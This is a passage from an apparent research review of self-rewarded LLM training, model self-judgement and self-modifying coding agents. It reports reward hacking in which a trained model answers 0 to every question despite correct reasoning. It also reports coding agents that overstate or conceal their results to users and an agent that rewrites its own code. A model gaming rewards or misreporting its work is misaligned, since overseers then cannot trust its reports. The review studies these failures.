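Majority voting needs answers that a program can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, removed that requirement with a method called Intuitor, which rewards a model for being confident while it writes. Its measure, self-certainty, is how far the model's probabilities for the next word are from being equal, averaged over the whole text. For one step with a vocabulary of V entries and probabilities p_j, it is

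−(1/V) Σ_j ln(V·p_j).

With a vocabulary of four words, equal probabilities score 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08. The formula includes no term for the question or for whether the favoured word is a good one. Intuitor replaces the usual reward in GRPO with this score.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH and compared three rewards. The last two columns show results on programming tests, which none of these versions of the model was trained for.

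| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, rewarding the model by voting worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers, and rewarding self-certainty worked slightly worse. In programming, self-certainty was clearly the best of the three. Zhao, Kang and colleagues attribute this to self-certainty rewarding the whole text, including the reasoning, while the other two rewards depend only on the final answer.

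The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1% when the reward was self-certainty, and to 74.7% when the reward was based on correct answers. Before training, the model had mostly produced repetitive text. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from a measure of its own confidence, so most of the improvement probably came from abilities it already had but rarely expressed in a usable answer. He and colleagues cite similar work that traces the early gains from such rewards to learning the right output format.

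### A control for the gains

If a model can improve just by learning how to present its answers, improvement under a self-assigned reward does not show that the reward distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training the same model with rewards unrelated to correctness. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that random or wrong rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones, but that methods that worked on one family of models often failed on others.

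Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct labels for a chosen share of 2,048 training questions with the wrong answers that the model gave most often. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science when 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did worse once half the labels were wrong. The Llama model trained on mathematics matched the corrupted labels almost as readily as the true ones.

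He and colleagues went further and trained on 32 problems chosen because nearly every majority answer was wrong. They drew 64 answers per problem and kept problems where a wrong answer had more than 40% of the vote. During training, each label was the majority vote of eight answers. One or two of the 32 labels were right at a few early steps, and none were right after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose, and correct labels cannot explain the gain because there were almost none.

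These results weaken the evidence for TTRL, because Zuo and colleagues compared their trained models mainly with the untrained ones, and their largest gains came from the Qwen family. This objection applies less to their Llama results. They report that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500 after practising on those 500 questions. But when Rahman and colleagues trained the same model by majority vote on 1,024 other mathematics problems, its test performance got worse. For this model, the benefit of voting may be limited to the questions it votes on, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

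### When the model also writes the questions

The questions in all these experiments came from people. In R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model also writes the questions. According to He and colleagues, the model that answers them (the solver) trains on majority votes, while the model that writes them (the proposer) gets the most reward when the solver is about 50% confident, with a penalty for repetition.

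Like Absolute Zero, R-Zero aims to reward moderately difficult exercises. Absolute Zero measures the success rate by running programs, but R-Zero can only measure how often the solver's answers agree with each other. Agreement of 50% may mean that a question is at the edge of the solver's ability, but it can also mean that the question is ambiguous or, like the coin-toss game, offers nothing to learn.

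Such a reward can also make the labels less accurate as training continues, even if the solver is not getting worse at anything. The solver's answers to older questions become more consistent, so the proposer has to find new questions that produce conflicting answers, and votes are generally less reliable on those. Liu and colleagues attributed R-Zero's later decline to a shortage of learnable information, but a growing share of wrong labels could also contribute.

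### How the training breaks down

Shafayat and colleagues found reward hacking under majority voting in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), and Rahman and colleagues cite their work as evidence that long training on such rewards can end in collapse. A later study by He and colleagues compared five self-assigned rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early on, training with majority voting matched or beat training with correct answers on three competition benchmarks. As training continued, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

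The rewards failed in different ways. Models trained with majority voting and self-certainty declined slowest. Another reward was the probability of the whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its parts and so favors short texts. If every word has a probability of 90%, a 10-word text has a probability of 35% and a 100-word text 0.003%. The model trained with this reward learned to write very short answers. Two other rewards averaged the model's confidence over the text. Models trained with these padded their answers with repetition, which raises the average because a phrase becomes easier to predict each time it recurs.

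Better settings delayed collapse but rarely prevented it. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per vote and within 220 steps with 16, but with eight or fewer it stayed stable through one pass over the problems. He et al. argue that more votes push the model more strongly towards the answer it already gives most often. Updating after every problem, so that later updates used rewards from an outdated model, caused collapse within 20 steps. A penalty for drifting from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

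The choice of model mattered more. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. With a 1.5B Qwen model that had already been trained on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout. In the two same-family pairs that He and colleagues compared, the larger model collapsed sooner. Zuo and colleagues had concluded that larger models benefit more from voting because their votes are more accurate. Both findings can be true, since a larger model may gain more in a short run and still collapse earlier in a long one.

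In one of the clearest cases of collapse, Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's own attempts. Performance improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, they report, the model gave 0 as its final answer to every question. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, it worked out the correct 68.4 grams in its reasoning but then answered 0. It did the same on a question about the top speed of a wheel, after writing the right formula in its reasoning. Because all the attempts agreed, each earned the full reward.

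The sharpening theorem does not predict this outcome. Under the theorem, the model settles on the answer it initially favoured for each question, and 0 is an unlikely initial favourite for a quantity of sugar. The result looks more like the shared error in the account by Wilson and colleagues, where mistakes on many questions push the model in the same direction. Giving the same answer to every question is the easiest way to get agreement. The model could evidently still solve the two problems, since its reasoning contained the solutions, but it had learned to report a different answer.

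Of the models Rahman and colleagues trained this way, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had seen much extra mathematical text, improved steadily when the reward came from majority voting. When the reward was self-certainty, even that model collapsed after about 200 training steps in mathematics. Earlier, He and colleagues had found self-certainty unusually stable, though it brought little improvement. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) also examines whether gains from average self-certainty last, and proposes using the signal selectively by comparing answers with one another.

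The failures occurred even though Rahman and colleagues had used correct answers to choose the training questions. They kept only questions that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, which excluded every question it never solved. A learner without an answer key could not make that selection.

Majority voting did work as a reward for Llama-3.2-3B when the base model was first trained on written-out reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems. This first stage still required correct answers, because it used only reasoning that ended in the correct answer. Training with majority voting then raised the model's scores on outside tests, and raised them more if the model had also been trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand. Training first on the same solutions without the reasoning did not help.

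### Small sets of questions

Collapse also depends on how many different problems a model trains on. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 updates, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Training stayed stable on sets of 128 or fewer problems but led to reward hacking on sets of 512 or more. None of the three repeat runs with 32 problems collapsed, while all three with 512 did.

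He et al. suspect that memorising a small training set, normally a risk, protects the model here. With 32 problems, it can reach full agreement by settling on 32 separate answers, which requires little change elsewhere. With thousands, it has to adopt habits that produce agreement across all of them, such as always answering 0. Their measure of the model's overall drift supports this explanation, reaching 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

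Test-time training usually uses small datasets, which helps explain why the results of Zuo and colleagues look so good. When He and colleagues trained a model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, the voting reward and true accuracy both rose and then levelled off.

They also trained the model on 25 problems separately, with a reward for confidence. Two of its preferred answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. In the other 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred. They then trained it on six problems where its most confident attempt was mostly wrong, again one at a time, and tested it on two other problems. Its answers to both went from wrong to right, but these were the same two problems that had become right in the first experiment, so the model may have been close to solving them anyway. The result shows that training on a wrong answer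 can help with other problems, but gives little indication of how often.

### Using collapse as a measurement

He et al. turned the pattern of collapse into a test for choosing models. A model's collapse step is the first training step at which fewer than 1% of its voting rewards are correct. This happens when nearly all attempts agree on wrong answers, so attempts that should get a reward of 0 get 1 instead. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models from three families collapsed after 14 to 195 steps.

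Models that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers. The collapse step tracked those gains at least as well as the usual measure, the number of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Finding the collapse step for all seven models took about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training them with correct answers.

He and colleagues say another advantage of the test is that it needs no correct answers. The training doesn't need them, but their definition does, because the share of rewards that are correct can't be measured without an answer key. The voting reward alone would not solve this, because it rises towards 1 in a collapsing run but also did so in the healthy run on 32 problems.

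### Checking instead of voting

A model can also assess an attempt by checking it. He and colleagues tried this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. The model wrote a solution, then judged it under a separate instruction, and its judgment served as the reward. The researchers trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others.

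Self-checking worked much better than a reward for confidence. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate as the solver began to exploit the checker, but they then recovered, and true performance kept improving. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version improved with one wording of the checking instruction and failed with another.

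He and colleagues classify this as an external reward because the rules of arithmetic determine whether a solution is right. In their experiment, though, the model applied those rules itself and could misapply them, so the reward was still self-assigned. The task also made judging far easier than solving. For the smaller base model, the share of correct verdicts settled only somewhere above one half, and a single puzzle game doesn't show whether a learner would keep grading itself accurately where checking takes more skill. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool for the check instead. It describes how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from round to round under TTRL, and how a tool's verdict can correct the label.

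### Separating the questions from the reward

Most of this work attributes collapse to a fault in the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that when a system writes its own questions, the choice of which questions enter training matters more than the reward. They call the filter that makes this choice a data gate, and they varied it separately from the rewards.

The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, sets itself exercises like the deduction tasks in Absolute Zero, where it predicts the output of a Python program. When the gate is on, a program enters training only if it finishes and gives the same output in two runs. When the gate is off, every readable proposal enters training.

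The solver's reward is either grounded or self-assigned. The grounded reward is 1 for matching Python's output. The self-assigned reward is the share of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer, so an answer that appears 12 times gets 0.75. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight further attempts. Success means matching Python's output if the proposer's reward is grounded, or matching the output the proposer claimed if it is self-assigned.

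Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations. The last two columns give accuracy on test questions in Python and in a miniature language that they built as a control. The untrained model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the miniature language.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Miniature language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 71% | 61% |
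| Grounded | Self-assigned | On | 67% | 63% |
| Self-assigned | Self-assigned | On | 67% | 60% |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Self-assigned | Grounded | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Grounded | Self-assigned | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Self-assigned | Self-assigned | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, the gate determined whether the model learned or collapsed. Among runs with a gate, the choice of reward changed the result by only four percentage points. The same pattern appeared on two other kinds of test, one on finding an input that produces a given output and one on writing code.

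Without the gate, the solver failed in one of two ways, depending on the reward. With a self-assigned reward, its attempts agreed completely after about 200 steps, but almost none were right. With a grounded reward, training filled up with programs whose output depended on details such as Python's random ordering of some data or the way it displays decimals. These programs have no single right answer, so comparing an attempt with one output gives the solver no useful feedback, and the reward was grounded only nominally.

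### The miniature language

Pu and colleagues designed the miniature language to rule out such ambiguity. It has 15 operations on two whole-number variables, and every expression it accepts has exactly one whole-number result. The language also cannot have appeared in the model's earlier training. The gate here admits an expression only if it gives a result for all 25 combinations of small test values, which excludes, for example, division by zero.

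Runs with a self-assigned solver reward and no gate still fell below the starting score, so unclear outputs cannot be the whole cause of collapse. Runs with a grounded solver reward stayed near the starting score, which is an exception to the paper's broad claim that no reward is enough without a gate. Pu and colleagues explain the exception by saying that the language itself serves as the gate.

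The test for this language had only 150 questions per run, so a score near 53% has a standard error of about four percentage points. The drop to 18% is far too large to be chance, but the run that scored 58% without a gate is hard to tell apart from the runs that scored 60% to 63% with one. Clear questions and a grounded reward may have been enough for some learning, but the experiment is too small to tell.

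The miniature-language result also gives little support to what Pu and colleagues call the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". In Python without the gate, the solver that assigned its own reward collapsed faster when the proposer's reward was grounded. They explain that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver reaches false agreement sooner. But in the miniature language, the solver ended at 38% with the grounded proposer and 18% with the ungrounded one. The explanation also fits poorly with their definition of the proposer's reward, which is highest for programs that the solver never gets right, so a program with an unstable output would receive a high reward. Absolute Zero gives no reward for tasks that the solver always fails, but none of the seven runs tested whether that rule would slow the collapse.

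### A gate that leaks

In the next experiment, the gate let through a fixed fraction of the programs that had failed the check. Both rewards were self-assigned. The gap in the table is the solver's average reward minus its true accuracy in training. Pu and colleagues give numerical values for this gap only at the two lowest leak rates.

| Failed programs admitted | Gap in training | Accuracy on output prediction |
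|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 67.4% |
| 5% | 0.44 | 66.8% |
| 20% | – | 65.1% |
| 40% | – | 0.4% |

A leak of 5% inflated the reward considerably but barely affected test accuracy. Accuracy disappeared between leaks of 20% and 40%. An average over several kinds of test did not show this, because at a 40% leak it was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%. Someone who watched only that average would have thought the model was making no progress, when it had lost the skill it was practising.

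The share of bad programs in training depends on both the leak rate and how many bad programs the proposer writes. With a leak rate of 40%, 29% of the admitted programs are bad if half of the proposer's programs are bad, and 78% are bad if nine in ten are. A proposer that gets worse can therefore increase the share of bad programs in its own training even if the gate stays the same. Pu and colleagues propose such a feedback loop to explain why collapse occurred while the gate still distinguished good programs from bad ones.

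The early warning in the second column also relies on Python, because the gap can be detected only with the true outputs. The model has access only to the reward, which is highest when all attempts agree.

Late in training, even the perfect gate let fewer than 1% of proposals into the pool. The model wrote up to 128 proposals per step, so it gained at most about one new exercise each step. It learned quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly from old exercises until about step 440, and then stalled. When Pu and colleagues loosened a strict gate after 150 steps to let in 5% of the failed programs, accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% for the run that stayed strict.

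That result is puzzling, because the run with a 5% leak from the start ended at about 67%. Perhaps a late leak does more harm than an early one, or perhaps two runs with the same settings can differ by that much. Pu and colleagues used one small base model and do not state how many times they repeated each run, so it is unclear which explanation is right. The contrast between roughly 70% and almost zero appears in every Python run and is unlikely to be due to chance. The finer comparisons, including the one behind the paradox, need to be checked with repeated runs.

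### Whether a gate is enough

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is sufficient for stability, even when the reward has no access to the truth. The self-rewarded solver's reward did lack that access, since Python never marked its answers. But Python still ran every program in every gated run and removed the questions that had no definite answer, on which false agreement is easiest to reach. Even the most self-reliant of the stable runs therefore depended on an outside check on its questions. No comparable program can establish whether a question about history or medicine has a definite answer.

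The other experiments also count against the general claim. He and colleagues used mathematics problems that came from people and had known answers, so the problems would have passed any reasonable gate. Majority voting on them still collapsed after about 1,000 steps in the most stable setting. Rahman and colleagues used science questions that also had known answers, and the model ended up answering 0.

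Several differences could explain why the gated runs did not collapse. Predicting the output of a short program may be a task on which the model's most common answer is usually right, or becomes right early. The reward also gave credit for partial agreement instead of rewarding only the winning answer. The runs were also shorter. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps with eight questions per step, or 5,600 questions in all, while the run that collapsed after 1,000 steps had used about 64,000. A gated run of that length, with the solver still rewarding itself, would show whether the gate prevents collapse or only delays it.

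## Measurements of how accurately models judge their own work

In the training experiments, poor self-judgement showed up indirectly, as a fall in accuracy hundreds of steps later. Researchers can also measure self-judgement directly by keeping the model fixed, asking it how likely its work is to be right, and comparing its reply with an answer key or a hidden test.

### Calibration and telling right from wrong

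A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Three hypothetical models, each right on 50 of 100 questions, show why calibration is not enough.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50 | 40 |
| A | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| B | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| C | 90% | 50 | 40 |
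| C | 70% | 50 | 10 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. It is zero for A and B, and 0.3 for C, which is overconfident by 30 points on average. The usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.8 for both A and C. B gives every answer the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and its estimates can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

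Anyone with a record of C's past results could correct its estimates by reading 90% as 80% and 70% as 20%. *Last Step Matters* (2026) points out that correcting estimates without changing their order leaves the AUROC unchanged. For the same reason, no correction can repair B.

### Predicting success in advance

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked language models for the probability that they knew the answer to a question. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that those models could predict which questions they would get right, and extends the idea to agents.

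*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how well models predict their own success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't. More capable Claude models were better at both estimating their success rate and distinguishing the tasks, but this trend did not appear among the Llama or GPT models.

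They then offered the models 512 sequences of nine jobs, where each success earned $1 and each failure lost $1. They picked tasks that the model had an even chance of solving, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average. All the models kept predicting success rates above 50%, even after repeated failures. Some, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, still began to turn down more jobs and earned much more, although they had hardly improved at telling which tasks they would solve.

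Model C, for example, would accept all 100 jobs, because even a 70% estimate makes a job seem worth taking, and it would earn nothing. If it lowered every estimate by 30 points, it would turn down the second group and earn $30 from the first, and its AUROC would stay the same.

### Checking and correcting

Huang and colleagues (2023) asked whether models could correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Kaddour and colleagues report that the models struggled to do so and often did worse after trying. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, then reviews its answers. If it corrects 30% of the wrong answers but changes 20% of the right ones to wrong ones, it gains 9 and loses 14, and its score drops to 65. A 2024 review by Kamoi and colleagues found that models benefited from prompted feedback only on certain tasks.

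Self-correction requires the model to find a better answer, but choosing among existing answers only requires it to recognise one. Song and colleagues (2024) defined the generation-verification gap as the improvement in average quality when a model's own verdicts filter or reweight its answers. In the simplest case, the model keeps only the answers that it judges correct. If a share p of its answers are right, and it passes right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, the gap is

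p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The gap is positive exactly when t − f (J in the noisy-judge theory) is positive. With p = 0.4, t = 0.9 and f = 0.6, half the answers that pass are right, so the gap is 10 percentage points. If f falls to 0.2, three quarters are right and the gap is 35 points.

The gap can be large when a solution is hard to find but easy to check, as in Sudoku or the Countdown puzzles of the previous section. It is likely to be small for a half-remembered date, because checking the date takes the same knowledge as supplying it. Software falls in between, because a test can quickly show how a program behaves in one case, but a reviewer who only reads the code must work out how it behaves in every case that matters, including those its author overlooked.

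### Favouring familiar or polished work

According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that language models recognise their own text and prefer it. Models that were better at recognising their own text preferred it more strongly, and fine-tuning increased both recognition and preference.

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To separate this from bias, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank that a model gives its own answer with the average rank that other models give the same answer. If the other models rank it third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is one rank.

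*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested as a judge of work involving images and text. It also suggests that related models favour one another, because nine of 12 comparisons among Qwen-based models were positive. The evidence for this second finding is weak, since 12 fair coin flips would give nine or more heads about 7% of the time.

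In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues on 25 software tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own code changes (patches) an average 74% chance of being correct and Gemini 3 Pro's patches 51%. Some of that gap may reflect real quality, because on the full set of 100 tasks 35% of GPT's patches passed, compared with 22% of Gemini's. Gemini rated GPT's patches at 91% and its own at 72%, so self-preference cannot explain why both models were overconfident.

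Judges can also respond to features that have little to do with quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) cites studies showing that an answer's length and its position in a comparison affect the verdict. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) avoids using language models for scoring, citing research in which judges missed errors in code or changed their verdict because of inserted text.

There is less direct evidence about whether newer judges resist such influences. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, a model gave a browser task a 45% chance of success before anyone had attempted it, because the right setting would be hard to find. After it read a plausible patch, its estimate rose to 82%, but the patch failed. On average, though, seeing a patch raised GPT's estimate only slightly, from 70% to about 74%, and lowered the other two models' estimates.

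### Agents that read finished code

The main experiment by Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of tasks that require substantial changes to real software. Three models wrote patches, and the benchmark's tests determined which ones worked. Another agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, after reading the finished patch, or after reading the patch with instructions to look for bugs. This agent could read and search the code but not run it.

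| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence before the work | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Overconfidence after reading the patch | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overconfidence when looking for bugs | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reading the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
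| AUROC when looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

There is no sign that reading the patch helped agents tell successes from failures. For all three models, the agent that had read the patch did slightly worse than the one that had seen only the task, though each difference is well within the margin of error because each model had only 22 to 35 successes.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 or 0). It penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination, and lower scores are better. An agent that ignored the task and always gave its model's true success rate would score 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The agents that read the patches scored 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36.

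Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Confidence fell as the work went on in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, so a rule that stopped work when confidence dropped would have abandoned successful attempts almost as readily as failed ones.

Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite trend on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set. They asked the working agent for an estimate after every action, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The two studies used different models, tasks and questions, so it is unclear why the trends differed. In both, experience of the task helped less than one would expect. Only four of the ten models Barkan and colleagues tested were significantly better at telling success from failure after finishing than after their first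 action, and models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

*Last Step Matters* also found overconfidence on long tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but the success rate was 31%. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, still more than 30 points above the success rate.

### Agents that can test their work

Agents can usually run the code they are judging. *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark from the company Mercor, gives agents 4 to 18 hours for an engineering task, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. They can develop their solutions using example cases or other evidence, and a separate program then scores the result on hidden cases. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of what is achievable. Fourteen models each attempted all 26 tasks eight times, a total of 2,912 runs.

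After each run, the same model read the log and forecast the hidden score. Cole and colleagues analysed the forecasts on the 21 tasks where they could also score the visible cases. All 14 models overestimated the hidden score, by 21 points on average (95% interval 18 to 25). The average hidden score was about 26. The models also gave ranges that they expected to contain the score 80% of the time. The ranges contained it in 55% of runs, and the score fell below them in 44% of runs.

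The agents' main error was underestimating how much their scores would drop on cases they had not seen. Solutions scored 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones, but the agents expected a difference of only 5.5. Even on the 14 tasks where they predicted their visible scores closely, they expected a drop of 7 points, and the actual drop was 20. On a task about detecting faults in machine bearings, every solution scored perfectly on the visible data, but the average hidden score was 33. One in seven software attempts passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

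The agents were much better at choosing between versions of their own work. Choosing whichever of eight attempts had the best visible score raised the average hidden score from 25.8 to 32.2, while a perfect choice would have raised it to 38.0. Choosing by the agent's own forecast achieved 41% of the possible gain, so the forecasts produced a positive generation-verification gap even though they were far too high. Within a single run, the version the agent submitted scored on average less than two points below its best. Choosing between versions is an easier test than the one Kaddour and colleagues set, because it compares solutions to the same task and the agents could use test results.

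Cole and colleagues gave finished runs on two tasks another hour, and told some agents to test each change and keep the original unless the new version did better. These agents resubmitted their work unchanged more often (18% against 3%), but their scores were no better than those of agents without the instruction. When the extra hour made a solution worse, its score on the visible cases held steady or rose nearly nine times in ten. The agents had outside feedback, unlike the models in Huang and colleagues' study, but the visible cases usually did not reveal the damage.

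The decision to stop also depended on the time limit, not only on the state of the work. Cole and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14 points higher on an aircraft design task when told it had eight hours instead of four, although 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the four-hour limit, it typically stopped after about an hour. By then it had used up its fixed number of test flights, because it spaced them according to the deadline.

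Mercor's reviewers rejected tasks on which a leading agent did well. This lowers the scores and may make the agents look more overconfident than they would on typical engineering work. The estimates that agents wrote down during their runs were 25 points too high on average, so the optimism was not caused by asking for a forecast afterwards.

### What agents tell their users

An agent's report to its user can be wrong even if the agent would have expressed doubt when asked directly. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) identified 235 claims in which coding agents overstated what they had achieved. In 110 of these, the agent claimed to have finished work that was incomplete. In 56, it treated a limited check as proof of a broader claim. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real software and then assured the user that it would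 start without hanging.

Concealment can also make self-reports inaccurate. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Guo and colleagues made tasks impossible by breaking tools or removing files. Agents sometimes hid the problem and reported success. The same paper cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes. This percentage doesn't show how often ordinary reports are false, because it covers only the problems found.

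### What improves self-judgement

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. Claude's calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.24, while its cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. The instruction lowered GPT's estimates almost equally for good and bad patches, so GPT became no better at telling them apart. Statistically correcting GPT's original estimates reduced its calibration error to 0.01 without the extra review, but fitting such a correction requires known outcomes. Claude's and Gemini's confidence fell more on bad patches than on good ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

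The agents reviewing the patches had a fresh context, but this was not enough to make their judgments accurate. Having a different model review the patches did not help either in the 25-task comparison. GPT's calibration error was 0.38 on its own patches and 0.44 on Gemini's, while Gemini had an error of 0.56 on both sets. The models also made similar mistakes. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. When the models looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct.

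Training can modestly improve an agent's ability to predict whether it will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter agent for accurate confidence estimates in simulated environments. Depending on the reward, the AUROC over the first two steps rose by 0.048 to 0.101, compared with 0.019 when training rewarded only the format. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, close to the success rate of about 6%, so much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success was rare.

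Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models*, built such forecasts into a curriculum like that of Absolute Zero. The proposer predicts how many of the solver's eight attempts will succeed, and its reward is

1 − |predicted success rate − actual success rate|.

This score rose from 0.2 to over 0.6 in about 50 training steps, but a proposer that always predicted four successes out of eight would score at least 0.5, because its error could not exceed one half. The proposer can also raise its score by writing tasks whose difficulty is easy to predict.

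Even so, the trained model averaged 28.0% on mathematics tests, compared with 22.3% for Absolute Zero using the same starting model. The instructions also told the proposer to aim for medium difficulty, so better forecasts may not explain the whole gain. The average rose to 32.3% when the system could request solutions from a larger model for tasks that looked hard and unfamiliar. It used 157 such solutions in 12,800 tasks, and the benefit almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the ranking that selected them. An imperfect forecast may therefore be good enough for deciding when to ask for help, although the system still used Python to check the answers.

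### When the solver learns from the verdict

Most of these measurements use work from models that were not training against the judge. A solver that trains on the judge's verdicts can make the judge's rare mistakes common, as in the sorting example.

The meaning of a confidence score can also change during training. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which the whole distribution of Qwen3-8B's confidence scores rose over roughly the first 100 steps. A threshold that separated good answers from bad ones before training would have let through a different mix afterwards.

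*OWE-Bench* contains a possible example from a finished model. On two tasks of reconstructing machine parts from drawings or scans, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first of the 14 models on the visible parts but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones. On all three of the benchmark's reconstruction tasks, choosing Argon's attempt with the best visible score worked no better than choosing one at random, although the visible score was a useful guide for most models. Cole and colleagues suggest that training which rewards passing visible tests might cause this kind of fit to the visible parts, but they have not tested this.

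## Observations of AI research agents and laboratories' own measures of progress

A research agent judges its own work before anyone else sees it, when it decides which experiment to run, whether a result is real and when to stop. Developers have built such agents mainly for problems with a fixed test, such as one that measures the share of programming tasks solved, so that the test score can take precedence over the agent's opinion.

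### An agent that rewrites its own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent rewrite its own program. The name comes from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for ordinary software, so the Darwin version makes a change and then measures the result. The agent rewrites only the Python code that gives its language model tools and instructions, and the model's parameters stay fixed.

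A run begins with one simple agent and builds up an archive of agents. In each round, a program picks a parent from the archive. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which creates a new agent. The new agent takes the benchmark and joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if its score is poor. When picking the next parent, the program favours agents with high scores and few offspring. An agent therefore uses its own analysis to choose what to try, but how many descendants it is likely to have depends on its benchmark score.

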